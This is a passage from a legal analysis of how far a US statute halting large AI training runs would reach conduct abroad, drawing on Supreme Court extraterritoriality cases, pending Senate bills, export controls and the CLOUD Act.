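Six people from Mali alleged that traffickers had taken them to Ivory Coast as children and enslaved them on cocoa farms. They sued two American companies, Nestlé USA and Cargill, under the Alien Tort Statute. Neither company owned the farms, but both bought cocoa from them and gave them training, fertiliser, tools and cash. The plaintiffs argued that this aided forced labour, and that the companies had made or approved every major operational decision in the United States. The Ninth Circuit let the suit go ahead.

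In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), eight justices held that allegations of "general corporate activity" in the United States were not enough to make the claim domestic. The parties disagreed about the statute's focus, but Justice Thomas found that the plaintiffs lost even on their own view, because nearly all the alleged help to the farms was given in Ivory Coast. Every large company makes decisions at headquarters, so if such activity were enough, almost any foreign wrong by an American company would count as domestic. *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023) lists *Nestlé* among the precedents requiring plaintiffs to show that conduct relevant to the statute's focus took place in the United States.

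This makes it harder for a government to reach the developer in case 1 through its head office. If the statute bans only training, a board vote in San Francisco to train in the Gulf looks much like the decisions in *Nestlé*. The Court did not decide whether more specific acts would be enough. An engineer in California who writes the training code, starts the run and repairs it when it fails is doing more than general corporate activity, though whether that work counts as training is a separate question.

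### Abitron and the requirement of domestic conduct

Before 2023, if a statute's focus was protecting people in the United States, a lawyer could argue that harm there made a case domestic. The U.S. Supreme Court largely foreclosed that argument in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023).

Hetronic, an American company, makes radio remote controls for construction equipment. Six foreign parties, known together as Abitron, had once distributed its products under licence. They came to believe they owned much of Hetronic's intellectual property and began selling their own products under the Hetronic brand. The goods were made in Europe and mostly sold there, but Transnational Litigation Blog notes that some ended up with American customers.

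Hetronic sued in Oklahoma over three groups of Abitron's sales: goods sold directly into the United States, goods sold to foreign buyers who named it as the final destination, and goods that never reached the country. The third group was by far the largest, making up about 97% of the total by Abitron's count. The Fashion Law's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc* reports that the jury still awarded Hetronic roughly $96 million for Abitron's use of the brand worldwide. The trial judge also barred Abitron from using the brand anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Establishing Borders on the Extraterritorial Reach of US Trademark Law* explains that the appeals court narrowed this order to certain countries. The appeals court left nearly all of the money in place because Abitron's foreign sales had taken business from an American company.

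All nine justices agreed that the award could not stand, but they disagreed about step two. The trademark provisions prohibit using a protected mark in commerce in a way that is likely to confuse consumers. Hetronic argued that the focus was protecting trademark owners' goodwill and preventing confusion, and the US government also emphasised confusion. Abitron argued that the focus was the infringing use. Alito, writing for five justices, held that whatever the focus, the relevant conduct was the use of the mark in commerce, which had to occur in the United States. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds Lanham Act Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* (2023) lists Thomas, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Jackson as the others in the majority.

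Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the other four, would have asked only whether Abitron's conduct was likely to confuse consumers in the United States. She pointed out that the Court's own definition of focus includes the people and interests that a statute protects, and that requiring domestic conduct gives little effect to that half of the definition. A label printed in Austria can confuse consumers in Ohio. She called on Congress to correct the result, and National Law Review's *Supreme Court Limits Foreign Reach of U.S. Trademark Law* quotes her warning that the result "significantly waters down protections for U.S. trademark owners".

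Alito answered that if likely confusion in the United States were enough, a plaintiff could present almost any foreign sale as a domestic case, and American courts would be policing trademarks in countries with their own trademark laws. Sotomayor seems to have the better reading of the earlier cases, which did describe a focus on people and interests. But Alito's rule is easier to apply, and it binds the lower courts.

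Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Alito's opinion and added a point that makes the rule less strict. She wrote that a mark is in use wherever it identifies the maker of the goods to buyers, even if the maker first sold them elsewhere. Foreign goods on sale in an American shop could therefore involve a domestic use of the mark. No other justice joined her concurrence, but Alito would have had no majority without her vote.

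The disagreement could decide a case about a danger that starts abroad. The foreign developer's model in case 5, for example, could help someone attack American hospitals. On Sotomayor's approach, the government could argue that a halt statute exists to protect people in the United States and so covers a foreign run likely to harm them. On Alito's approach, a ban on training that is silent about foreign conduct does not cover that run, even if the harm is nearly certain. Emergency legislation often opens with findings about the danger to the public, but under *Abitron* such findings cannot make a foreign training run domestic.

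Alito's worry about effects applies more strongly to AI than to remote controls. Anyone with an internet connection can send a model's output to the United States, so under an effects test with no further limit, every large training run in the world might count as domestic. Sotomayor's test required likely confusion, which judges have long experience assessing, but they have no comparable experience assessing the risk from a half-trained model.

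### A halt statute, verb by verb

No court has applied step two to a ban on AI development. Cases about patents, fraud and broadcasting support some inferences about the verbs a halt statute might use, but these inferences are informed guesses.

The sample ban provides that no person shall "conduct a training run" above the threshold. The developer would argue that training is computation and occurs where the chips are. The government would reply that people conduct training runs, and that these people were in California. *NTP v. Research in Motion* (2005), a patent case about BlackBerry devices, partly supports each side. The BlackBerry system sent emails through a relay in Canada. The Federal Circuit held that American customers used the system in the United States, because they controlled it and benefited from it there. But it also held that nobody had used the patented method in the United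 States, because one of the method's steps took place in Canada.

A training run is closer to a method than to a system, so the developer probably has the better argument. That argument is even stronger in the report's opening example, where the engineers also moved abroad. If a court counts computation by location, the split run in case 4 might also fall below the threshold.

A ban on directing a run would give the government a much stronger case. In *Nestlé*, the plaintiffs offered decisions at headquarters as proof of a different wrong. If Congress prohibited the directing itself, the instructions sent from California would be the relevant conduct. Wire fraud is a rough parallel. In *Bascuñán v. Elsaca* (2019), a Chilean businessman accused his cousin of stealing from him through a scheme that used New York bank accounts, and the Second Circuit held that the fraud was domestic where the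 use of American mail or wires was a core part of it. That reasoning fits an engineer who controls a Gulf cluster over the internet from San Francisco fairly well, but not a director who votes once a year for the company's budget. The ban could also cover American staff who steer the joint venture in case 2, even if the venture itself is not a US person.

Funding looks domestic when the money leaves an American account, but *Nestlé* makes this less certain, because the Court treated giving cash to the farms as conduct in Ivory Coast. An investor could argue that she likewise funded a laboratory where it received her money. The government would cite *Absolute Activist*, which locates a transaction where a party became bound to pay. A drafter can avoid most of the argument by prohibiting transfers "from the United States", which makes sending the money the prohibited act, as in *WesternGeco*.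 Even then, an American fund could have a Cayman Islands affiliate pay with money already held there.

Possessing weights is plainly domestic if the copy is on a server in Virginia. It is much less clear if the copy is in the Gulf and the only person with the password is in California. Under the criminal law doctrine of constructive possession, a person possesses something located elsewhere if they have the power and intention to control it, but the doctrine doesn't determine where the possession takes place. The judges who disagreed about Microsoft's emails would probably disagree about this too.

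Renting out computing capacity raises a similar difficulty in case 3. A US cloud company might sign the contract in Seattle and manage machines in the Gulf from there. If the statute bans "providing" capacity, a court would have to decide whether the providing happens in Seattle or in the Gulf. Banning entry into the contract, or management of the service from the United States, would focus the statute on an act on American soil.

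Deployment is the easiest of the statute's verbs for the government to apply when the users are American. Poland's public broadcaster streamed television programmes from its servers in Poland and let viewers in the United States watch 51 episodes to which another company held the North American rights. In *Spanski v. Telewizja Polska* (2018), the D.C. Circuit held that this was a domestic infringement of copyright because the broadcaster's performance took place on American screens. The decision predates *Abitron*, but it fits Jackson's view that use can occur where the product performs its function. A foreign company that sells Americans access to a banned model would have trouble distinguishing its case from *Spanski*, but the decision would not apply to a foreign company that trains the model and keeps it to itself.

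A silent statute that uses several of these verbs could deprive a foreign project of American managers, money, chips and customers. That might stop a project that depends on them. The run itself would remain lawful under US law, however, and a developer with foreign replacements could finish it.

### Four bills in Congress

Congress has enacted none of the four bills below. Any it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, but members often reintroduce old text, so the wording is worth checking now.

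The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), from September 2026, comes closest to a halt statute. It would ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026) says the bill defines this as a system that outperforms human cognition in most domains or tasks, or one that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The same bill would order an immediate pause in work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the sample ban. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

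A further ban covers systems with "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these traits as the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. According to Reason, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and deployment includes use inside the company.

At step one, "no person" would not extend these bans abroad, for the reasons the Court gave in *Kiobel* about "any civil action". The bill would reach abroad only if a separate clause addressed foreign conduct or the context gave an equally clear sign. With such a clause, the developer in case 1 could lose at step one, and the dispute would then be about how far the clause goes. Without one, each of the four verbs would require domestic conduct. The ban on developing would probably not cover a run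 in the Gulf, but the bans on funding and possessing could still apply to an American investor or an engineer with a copy of the weights at home. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, so an investor who never asked what a foreign laboratory was building might also be at risk.

The sponsors clearly had foreign development in mind. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office proposes to address it through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, and Roll Call reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department on agreements. A developer would cite this as evidence that Congress left foreign projects to diplomacy. The government could fairly reply that a country can negotiate about other countries' companies while regulating its own companies abroad. Neither argument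 provides a clear indication that the bans themselves apply abroad.

The same summary proposes penalties for anyone who tries to "violate or circumvent" the bans. If the bans do not cover foreign training, a developer that moves a training run to the Gulf can argue that it complied by leaving, even though the move looks like circumvention and might be planned in California. *Morrison*'s discussion of rules against evasion supports that argument.

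The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would do less. It directs the Energy Department to set up a programme for evaluating advanced AI, and developers would have to comply with it before deploying an advanced system "in interstate or foreign commerce". Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for violations at no less than $1 million a day. Under *Aramco*, the words "foreign commerce" are not a clear sign at step one that a statute applies abroad. At step two, the phrase resembles "use in commerce", which the Court in *Abitron* treated as the line between domestic and foreign cases.

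The deployment ban would probably cover a foreign company that offers its model to Americans, and an American company that sells access from California to customers in Brazil. It would probably not cover an American company's foreign branch that serves only foreign customers from machines abroad. For a halt, these territorial limits matter less than the ban's failure to cover training. A developer that trains a model in the Gulf without releasing it would not violate the ban even if the law applied there.

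Sanders's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), which the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to committee in March, would stop construction and upgrades of large AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers, communities and the environment. Step two is easy here because construction happens at the site, so the ban would cover building in Texas but not at the Emirati campus. On its own, the moratorium would give companies a reason to build abroad.

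Under the bill described in congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Shipping a chip from the United States is a domestic act, so under *WesternGeco* this provision could slow foreign construction without any clause about foreign conduct. Because the export provision expressly mentions foreign countries, it would also be harder to argue that the construction ban applies abroad without saying so, much as section 30(a) weakened the investors' argument in *Morrison*.

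Only the fourth bill plainly regulates what Americans do in another country. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act (S. 321) in January 2025. Its stated purpose is to prohibit "United States persons" from advancing AI capabilities within the People's Republic of China, and its restrictions include AI research there by Americans. A court could hardly limit a ban on research in China to conduct in the United States. Like the offence of murdering an American abroad, discussed in *RJR Nabisco*, the prohibited conduct can only happen outside the country. The provision would very likely pass step one without a general statement that it applies abroad.

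The wording that makes S. 321 clear also makes it narrow. Its ban on research in China would stop an American developer from training a model in Shanghai but not in Abu Dhabi. The joint venture in case 2 might also fall outside the ban, although the Americans working for it would be US persons.

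## Choosing the wording: clauses Congress has used to reach abroad

Hawley's bill makes its foreign reach plain by naming one country. Congress has written broader clauses in other fields, and a drafter can copy them. Most state that a ban applies abroad and require a connection to the United States that limits which foreign conduct it covers. The required connection needs as much care as the statement of foreign reach, because under *RJR Nabisco* a provision that passes step one covers all the foreign conduct its words describe.

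### Weapons bans with a list of links

The federal ban on atomic weapons, 42 U.S.C. 2122, makes it unlawful for any person, "inside or outside of the United States", to make or possess one, or to knowingly take part in developing one. After *Kiobel*, "any person" alone would not clearly show that the ban applies abroad, but "inside or outside of the United States" does. A separate subsection lists the grounds for US jurisdiction, any one of which is enough. They include an offence that occurs in or affects interstate or foreign commerce, an offence that a US national commits abroad, and helping or conspiring with a person whom the list already covers.

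The chemical weapons ban, *18 USC 229*, reaches abroad only through its list of covered conduct. The list includes conduct in the United States, conduct abroad by a US national, conduct against a US national who is abroad, and conduct against property that the US government owns, leases or uses anywhere. The list would make no sense if the ban stopped at the border, because it expressly includes acts outside the country.

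The ban on supporting foreign terrorist organisations, 18 U.S.C. 2339B, lists the links that give US courts jurisdiction and also states generally, in subsection (d), that there is "extraterritorial Federal jurisdiction" over the offence. The listed links cover permanent residents as well as citizens, and anyone whom the authorities bring into the United States or find there after the offence.

Courts have readily accepted clauses like these at step one, including the terrorism-support ban in the *RJR Nabisco* litigation. The Supreme Court did narrow the chemical weapons ban in *Bond v. United States* (2014), but for a domestic reason. A woman in Pennsylvania had spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's door handle and mailbox, and the Court doubted that Congress had meant to take over the policing of ordinary local crime. Courts are less likely to narrow a halt statute in this way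 if it applies only above a numerical threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, that ordinary local crime would not reach.

In a halt statute, a link to US nationals would cover the American engineers in case 1 and any Americans working for the joint venture in case 2. But it might miss the companies. The chemical weapons ban takes its definition of a US national from immigration law, where the term fits people much better than corporations. Links based on harm to Americans would add little, because a training run is not directed against anyone the way a weapon is.

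The commerce link could cover much more. In the sample ban, "in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce" was not a clear sign that the ban applied abroad. If "inside or outside of the United States" supplies that sign, the commerce phrase only has to identify which runs the act covers. It would then probably cover the split run in case 4 and the rented chips in case 3. It might even cover the foreign developer in case 5, although *RJR Nabisco* suggests that a court would require an effect on commerce that directly involves the United States.

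The terrorism statute's "found in" link would cover the same developer's chief engineer if she later changed planes in New York. It would put pressure on people who travel, but it would not help stop a run in progress.

### Duties that follow Americans abroad

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA) prohibits bribing foreign officials. For its first two decades, the government had to prove that a defendant had used the mails or some other means of interstate commerce (Linder and Sinnott, 2020, *Limits of FCPA Jurisdiction Over Foreigners After Hoskins*). An American who paid a cash bribe in Jakarta without any call, email or transfer through the United States could escape liability under the Act.

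Congress closed that gap in 1998 with a subsection headed "Alternative jurisdiction", now in *15 U.S.C. § 78dd–2*. It prohibits a "United States person" from corruptly doing "any act outside the United States" in furtherance of a bribe, whether or not the person uses interstate commerce. The description of the offence clearly shows that the law applies abroad, and the defendant's nationality provides the link to the United States. This wording would work well for a ban on training.

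The FCPA's definition of a US person would suit a halt statute less well. The 1998 clause on acts abroad covers only US persons, meaning US nationals and organisations formed under US law. An older part of the act covers any "domestic concern", which also includes foreigners who live in the United States and companies with their principal place of business there. A developer incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from San Francisco is a domestic concern but not a US person, so the 1998 clause does not cover what it does in the Gulf. A halt statute should use the wider definition, because a developer could otherwise avoid the statute by incorporating elsewhere.

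The 1998 amendments also extended the FCPA to other foreigners, but only for what they do while in US territory. Linder and Sinnott note that merely sending a wire transfer through the United States is not enough to cover them. Prosecutors tried to go further against Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive who worked in Paris for the French engineering group Alstom. They accused him of approving payments to consultants who bribed Indonesian officials so that Alstom and its Connecticut subsidiary would win a power-plant contract. Since he was not a US person and had not acted on US soil, they charged him with conspiring with people the FCPA did cover.

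The Second Circuit rejected that theory in *United States v. Hoskins* (2018). It held that Congress had carefully listed the kinds of people who could violate the act, so prosecutors could not use conspiracy or complicity to add others. They could still try to prove that Hoskins was an agent of the American subsidiary. A jury found that he was, but the trial judge threw out the bribery convictions for lack of evidence on that point, and the Second Circuit agreed in 2022.

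If a halt statute lists only US persons, a foreign chief scientist at the joint venture in case 2 could raise the same defence, even if she planned the run with her American colleagues. The atomic weapons and terrorism-support bans avoid this problem by expressly covering people who help or conspire with someone on their lists.

A drafter should also leave out the FCPA's defence for payments that were lawful under the written laws of the foreign official's country. If a halt statute had a similar defence, a host government could protect a run by passing a short law that permits it. The penalties would also need to change, because a company's fine for bribery is at most $2 million per violation, which is trivial compared with the cost of a large run. The provision on injunctions is worth copying, however, because it lets the Attorney General go to court when someone is "about to engage" in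 a violation, including one abroad.

Export-control law restricts the help Americans give others. In 2018 Congress authorised controls on the activities of US persons, "wherever located", that relate to certain weapons and foreign military or intelligence services. The Commerce Department's rules restrict "support", which can include any work that a person knows may assist a prohibited use. In October 2022 the department applied these rules to Americans who help make advanced chips at certain factories in China, and some American employees stopped work there within days. In May 2025 it warned that the rules might also apply to Americans who help train AI models for Chinese companies, if they know the models are meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

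These rules do not prohibit large training runs in general, and the 2018 statute probably doesn't authorise the department to prohibit them. But a halt statute could use the same structure and prohibit US persons, wherever they are, from supporting any run above the threshold. That would cover the developer in case 1, the American staff in case 2 and the cloud company in case 3. A foreign project could avoid the prohibition by employing no Americans and buying nothing from American companies, but that would be expensive at present, given the American share of the world's computing capacity.

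### Foreign companies that Americans control

A foreign subsidiary is a separate legal person, so a ban on US persons does not automatically include it. One way Congress has dealt with this is the control test it added to Title VII after Boureslan lost his case. Judges consider interrelated operations, common management, centralised control of labour relations and common ownership, so the test is flexible enough to cover a venture in which the American partner owns 49%. The drawback is that neither the venture nor the government can be sure whether the test is met until a judge rules, and by then the training run may be over.

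The Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012 is more definite. Before the Act, foreign subsidiaries of American companies could do business with Iran that their parents could not. Section 218 required the President to prohibit any foreign entity that a US person owns or controls from knowingly dealing with Iran in ways that would be illegal for the US person. A US person has control if it holds more than half of the entity's equity by vote or value, holds a majority of the board seats, or "otherwise" controls the entity's actions, policies or personnel decisions.

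The joint venture in case 2 fails the equity test by a little over one percentage point. It may still meet one of the other two tests, especially if the American partner supplies the designs and casts the decisive votes. A statute that used only the equity test would give developers a reason to set up 49% ventures.

The 2012 act puts the civil penalty on the American parent, which US officials can reach much more easily than the subsidiary. In 2020 Berkshire Hathaway paid $4.1 million over sales to Iran by a Turkish subsidiary, although the Treasury Department found that the subsidiary's managers had hidden the sales from their parent. Congress also let parents avoid liability by selling the subsidiary or ending their business with it within 180 days. In a halt statute, that option would let an American company sell a Gulf data centre to a foreign buyer that then completes the training run.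 A drafter who wants to allow time for sales should require the seller to stop the run before selling.

The outbound investment rules apply a control test directly to AI. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. It covers transactions by a US person and, according to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Rule*, certain transactions by a "controlled foreign entity". For an ordinary company, control means holding more than half of the voting interest or of the board's voting power.

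The rules require an American to notify the Treasury of certain investments in a company developing a system trained with more than 10²³ operations, and they prohibit the investment above 10²⁵ operations, according to LexBlog. The limit for a prohibited investment falls to 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, according to Robinson Cole. The rules also prohibit investments in systems designed for military or mass-surveillance use, whatever their size. A halt statute could copy the lower limit for biological data, since a model trained on such data might be dangerous well before it reached 10²⁶ operations.

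Under the outbound investment rules, an American parent must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent its controlled foreign entities from making a prohibited investment. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Outbound Investment Regulations*, the Treasury judges those steps partly by the agreements between parent and subsidiary and by how the parent uses its rights as a shareholder. This duty may be too weak for a halt. A parent could write sensible policies, fail to stop the run and argue that it had done all that was reasonable. Strict liability, as in the 2012 Iran law, would give the parent a stronger reason to stop the run.

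The same rules prohibit an American from "knowingly directing" a foreign company's transaction that would be illegal for a US person. This would help in case 2, because it covers the American executives of a venture that isn't a controlled foreign entity. But an executive can comply by recusing herself, and the foreign partners can go ahead without her. That makes sense for a rule about American money and expertise, but a halt statute with the same clause would not stop a training run.

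The Treasury issued these rules under an executive order based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute on economic emergencies. In December 2025 Congress put the programme into statute by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act extends the programme beyond China to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela's Maduro government, and gives the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations. Congress has therefore accepted restrictions on what Americans finance abroad in AI. But both the rules and the statute depend on ties to particular countries, so neither would normally cover an American developer's own data centre in the Gulf.

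### Chips made with American technology

Export controls can also follow goods. The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if a factory made it with equipment that is itself such a product. The rule specifies which destinations, customers or uses require a licence. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan that rely on American design software and tools, so the rule can cover a chip that has never been in the United States. The Commerce Department used the rule in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from foreign chipmakers, and extended it in 2022 to advanced computing chips for China.

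Courts have said little about the rule. Companies usually settle, as the disk-drive maker Seagate did in 2023, when it paid $300 million over foreign-made drives it had sold to Huawei. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control statute from ordinary court review.

If a case reached judgment, the government would have a good argument that the statute applies abroad, because it expressly covers shipments from one foreign country to another. Its argument that the rule covers foreign-made products would be weaker, because the statute refers only to items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and the Commerce Department's regulations define which foreign-made products those are. An agency's rule cannot reach further than the statute behind it, so a halt statute should itself define foreign direct products. International law also offers less support for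 covering foreign-made products, since the origin of goods is not among the six recognised bases for making law. European governments objected on that ground in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop their companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.

Export controls mainly regulate the movement of goods, but a halt would need to stop developers from using chips already in place. One existing export rule does restrict use, by barring anyone from using an item if they know that someone has violated the export rules in connection with it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break this rule, because Huawei had probably obtained them in violation of US controls. A halt statute could go further and prohibit anyone from using a covered chip for a run above the threshold, even if the original sale was legal.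 That would cover case 3 and any other run on American-designed chips, but not the developer in case 5, who has no such chips.

Renting a chip over the internet is harder to fit into export law. The customer gets the computing power while the chip stays where it is, and the Commerce Department has generally not treated that as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control foreign persons' remote access to export-controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it by a wide margin in January 2026, but it will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it. Even if it became law, it would regulate only access by foreign persons, so a halt statute would still need its own clause to cover an American developer that rents chips abroad.

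### The antitrust formula for effects

None of the links so far would reliably cover case 5, where the only tie to the United States is the harm a model might do there. A statute can use effects as the link, and antitrust law has the best-known formula. Under the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982, the main antitrust statute applies to conduct involving foreign commerce, apart from imports, only if the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on certain American commerce and that effect gives rise to a claim under antitrust law. Giudice, in *What Effects Are "Direct" Enough to Satisfy the FTAIA*, treats the second condition as a separate requirement that connects the effect to the plaintiff's own harm. The Supreme Court read that condition narrowly in *Empagran* (2004), partly for reasons of comity.

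Appeals courts disagree about the word "direct". In 2004 the Ninth Circuit required the effect to follow as an immediate consequence of the foreign conduct. The Seventh Circuit in 2012 and the Second Circuit in 2014 required only a reasonably proximate causal connection. The US antitrust agencies prefer that looser reading, according to Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Release Updated Antitrust Guidelines for International Enforcement and Cooperation*. In their view, an effect can be direct even if the conspirators sell their goods to independent foreign companies that resell them to Americans.

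The difference would matter a great deal for AI because a foreign model may harm someone in Ohio only after its developer releases it or a thief steals it, and someone then decides to misuse it. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, the harm would almost never be an immediate consequence of training. Under the looser reading, the government could argue that misuse is a natural result of building a model that can help attack hospitals, though the developer would reply that other people's crimes break the causal connection.

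The formula also requires that the conduct "has" an effect, and a half-finished training run may not have one yet. The effect must also be on commerce, while the main concern in an emergency would be deaths. A drafter should therefore refer to a substantial risk of death, injury or serious damage in the United States if the run continues, and leave out "direct". The clause would then cover case 5, but it would need a further limit to avoid covering almost every large run in the world. The size threshold helps narrow it, and requiring an official to make findings about a particular run would narrow it more.

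The 1982 act also has an awkward structure, because it states when the law does *not* apply and then makes an exception. Courts have disagreed about whether it limits what the antitrust laws prohibit or the courts' power to hear the case. The Justice Department's 2017 guidelines list appeals courts on both sides, including four that had reversed their earlier positions. A halt statute can avoid the dispute by stating that its ban applies to foreign runs that create the specified risk.

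### Dodd-Frank and the clause in the wrong place

Congress made a similar mistake in 2010, and the government spent years litigating over it. The House wrote the appeals courts' approach to foreign securities fraud into the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, framing it as a rule about jurisdiction. On June 24, 2010, the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Morrison* and held that a statute's reach abroad is a question of what the statute prohibits.

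The House approved the final text of Dodd-Frank six days later. Section 929P(b) gives the district courts "jurisdiction" over fraud cases brought by the SEC or the Justice Department if the defendant took significant steps towards the fraud in the United States, even if the trade took place abroad and involved only foreign investors. It also gives them jurisdiction over such cases if foreign conduct had a "foreseeable substantial effect" in the United States. Representative Paul Kanjorski, who had worked on the provision, told the House that it was meant to make the antifraud rules apply abroad in government cases.

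But the clause amended the sections on the courts' jurisdiction without providing that the antifraud rules apply abroad. It left section 10(b), the ban that *Morrison* had interpreted, unchanged. After *Morrison*, the courts already had jurisdiction over such cases, so a defendant could argue that Congress had given them no new power and had left section 10(b)'s territorial limit in place.

The argument reached a federal appeals court in *SEC v. Scoville* (2019). Charles Scoville ran his internet company, Traffic Monsoon, from Utah. It sold advertising packages called Adpacks, which cost $50 each and promised buyers up to $55 back if they clicked on a few advertisements a day. The SEC alleged that the company was a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier buyers with money from later ones. About 90% of the buyers lived outside the United States, and Scoville argued that under *Morrison* the fraud laws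 did not cover sales to them.

The Tenth Circuit ruled for the SEC. It acknowledged where Congress had put the clause but found from the context and history that Congress had "undoubtedly" meant the bans themselves to apply abroad when the clause's conditions were met. Scoville had taken significant steps in Utah, where he created and promoted the Adpacks. Judge Mary Beck Briscoe agreed with the result but would not have decided what section 929P(b) meant, because she thought the sales were domestic under *Morrison*. The Supreme Court declined to hear Scoville's appeal.

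The majority was probably right about what Congress wanted, since the clause would otherwise do nothing. Still, the result depended on judges willing to repair a drafting error, and a court with a stricter view of what counts as a clear sign might have refused. After *Al Otro Lado*, a halt statute should not rely on courts to repair its drafting errors.

The weapons bans also use the word "jurisdiction", and courts accept them. They differ in how they connect it to the offence. The chemical weapons list, for example, is in the same section as the ban and applies to "conduct prohibited by subsection (a)", including conduct outside the country. It is safer to write that the *prohibition* applies to the listed foreign conduct and to give the courts jurisdiction in a separate sentence.

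### Microsoft's emails and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of an email account that the government suspected was being used for drug trafficking. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, which authorised the warrant, had no provision on data held abroad. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were in Dublin. It had stored them there because of the country code the user gave when opening the account, and it had not checked that the code was accurate. It conceded that its staff could retrieve the emails from the United States.

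The magistrate and a district judge ordered Microsoft to comply. The Second Circuit reversed them in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), in an opinion by Judge Susan Carney. At step one, the government conceded that the warrant provisions did not apply abroad, but it argued that a warrant served on a company works like a subpoena, which can require the company to produce records wherever it keeps them. Carney answered that Congress had chosen the word "warrant", which traditionally authorises a search of a particular place in the country. At step two, she found that the invasion of privacy would occur in Dublin, which decided the case for Microsoft.

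Other judges read the same act differently. Google moved users' data between countries for business reasons and resisted two warrants by arguing that the data's location was decisive. The court in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google* (2017) rejected that argument because Google was in the United States and would disclose the data there. Because the act had no provision on data held abroad, the government's power depended on which court heard the case. A developer that moves a training run between data centres would create the same uncertainty under a halt statute with no provision on its reach abroad.

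Justice Department officials told Congress in June 2017 that the Microsoft ruling had "effectively hamstrung" investigators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. They proposed a short amendment, which members introduced in both houses in February 2018 as part of the CLOUD Act. The Supreme Court heard argument in the Microsoft case that month. Before the Court ruled, Congress attached the bill to a large spending act, which the President signed on March 23. The government then obtained a new warrant for the same emails, and in April the Court dismissed the case as moot.

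The *CLOUD Act* (2018) requires a service provider to preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is "within or outside of the United States". The duty depends on the provider's control over the data, so the customer's nationality and the server's location do not matter. The Justice Department's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* maintains that the Act only clarified existing law. The Second Circuit had held otherwise, but the new clause made that disagreement irrelevant.

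Similar wording would work well for data centres and model weights. A halt statute could require any company subject to US jurisdiction to stop covered runs on computing capacity in its possession, custody or control, wherever the machines are. This would cover the developer's own data centre in case 1 and the cloud company's machines in case 3. It would also settle whether an American company possesses weights it keeps on a server in the Gulf. It would not cover capacity a company had sold to someone else and no longer controlled.

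Congress also gave providers a way to raise conflicts with foreign law. Within 14 days of receiving a demand, a provider may ask the court to cancel or change it if the provider reasonably believes that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a qualifying foreign government. The court may grant the request only if it finds that disclosure would in fact break that law, that the customer is indeed foreign, and that the interests of justice require the change. On the last of these, the judge must consider, as appropriate:

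- the interests of the United States, including those of the investigators;
- the foreign government's interest in preventing the disclosure;
- the penalties that the provider or its employees might face because the two countries' laws conflict;
- the customer's location, nationality and connection to the United States;
- the provider's ties to the United States and presence there;
- the importance of the information to the investigation;
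- the chance of getting the information in time by less harmful means; and
- the interests of any foreign authority that asked the United States for help.

The procedure covers only governments that have made a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the act and give providers similar rights in their own law. Britain made the first such agreement, and most countries have none. The Congressional Research Service explains that for the laws of countries without an agreement, providers must rely on the older comity rules that judges developed, which the act leaves in place.

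A halt statute could include a similar hearing, but it should require the developer to pause its run while the court decides and keep a saved copy, so that it can resume if it wins. Under the CLOUD Act, a provider must preserve the data but need not hand it over while its request is pending, unless the court finds that immediate disclosure is necessary to prevent certain kinds of harm. Applied to AI, that default could let a developer finish its run before the judge ruled. The pause would cost money, especially for a developer renting thousands of idle chips, but a short deadline for the court would limit that cost.

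### The clause types compared

The ratings below assume the drafter attaches each clause to the ban itself. They are judgments about how a court would probably read the wording, since no court has applied any of these clauses to an AI halt.

| Clause type | Models | Clarity at step one | Breadth in an AI halt | Ease of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of links | Atomic weapons, chemical weapons and terrorism-support bans | Very high | Wide: cases 1 to 4 if the list names companies and includes commerce, and perhaps case 5 | Hard, because a developer must avoid every link |
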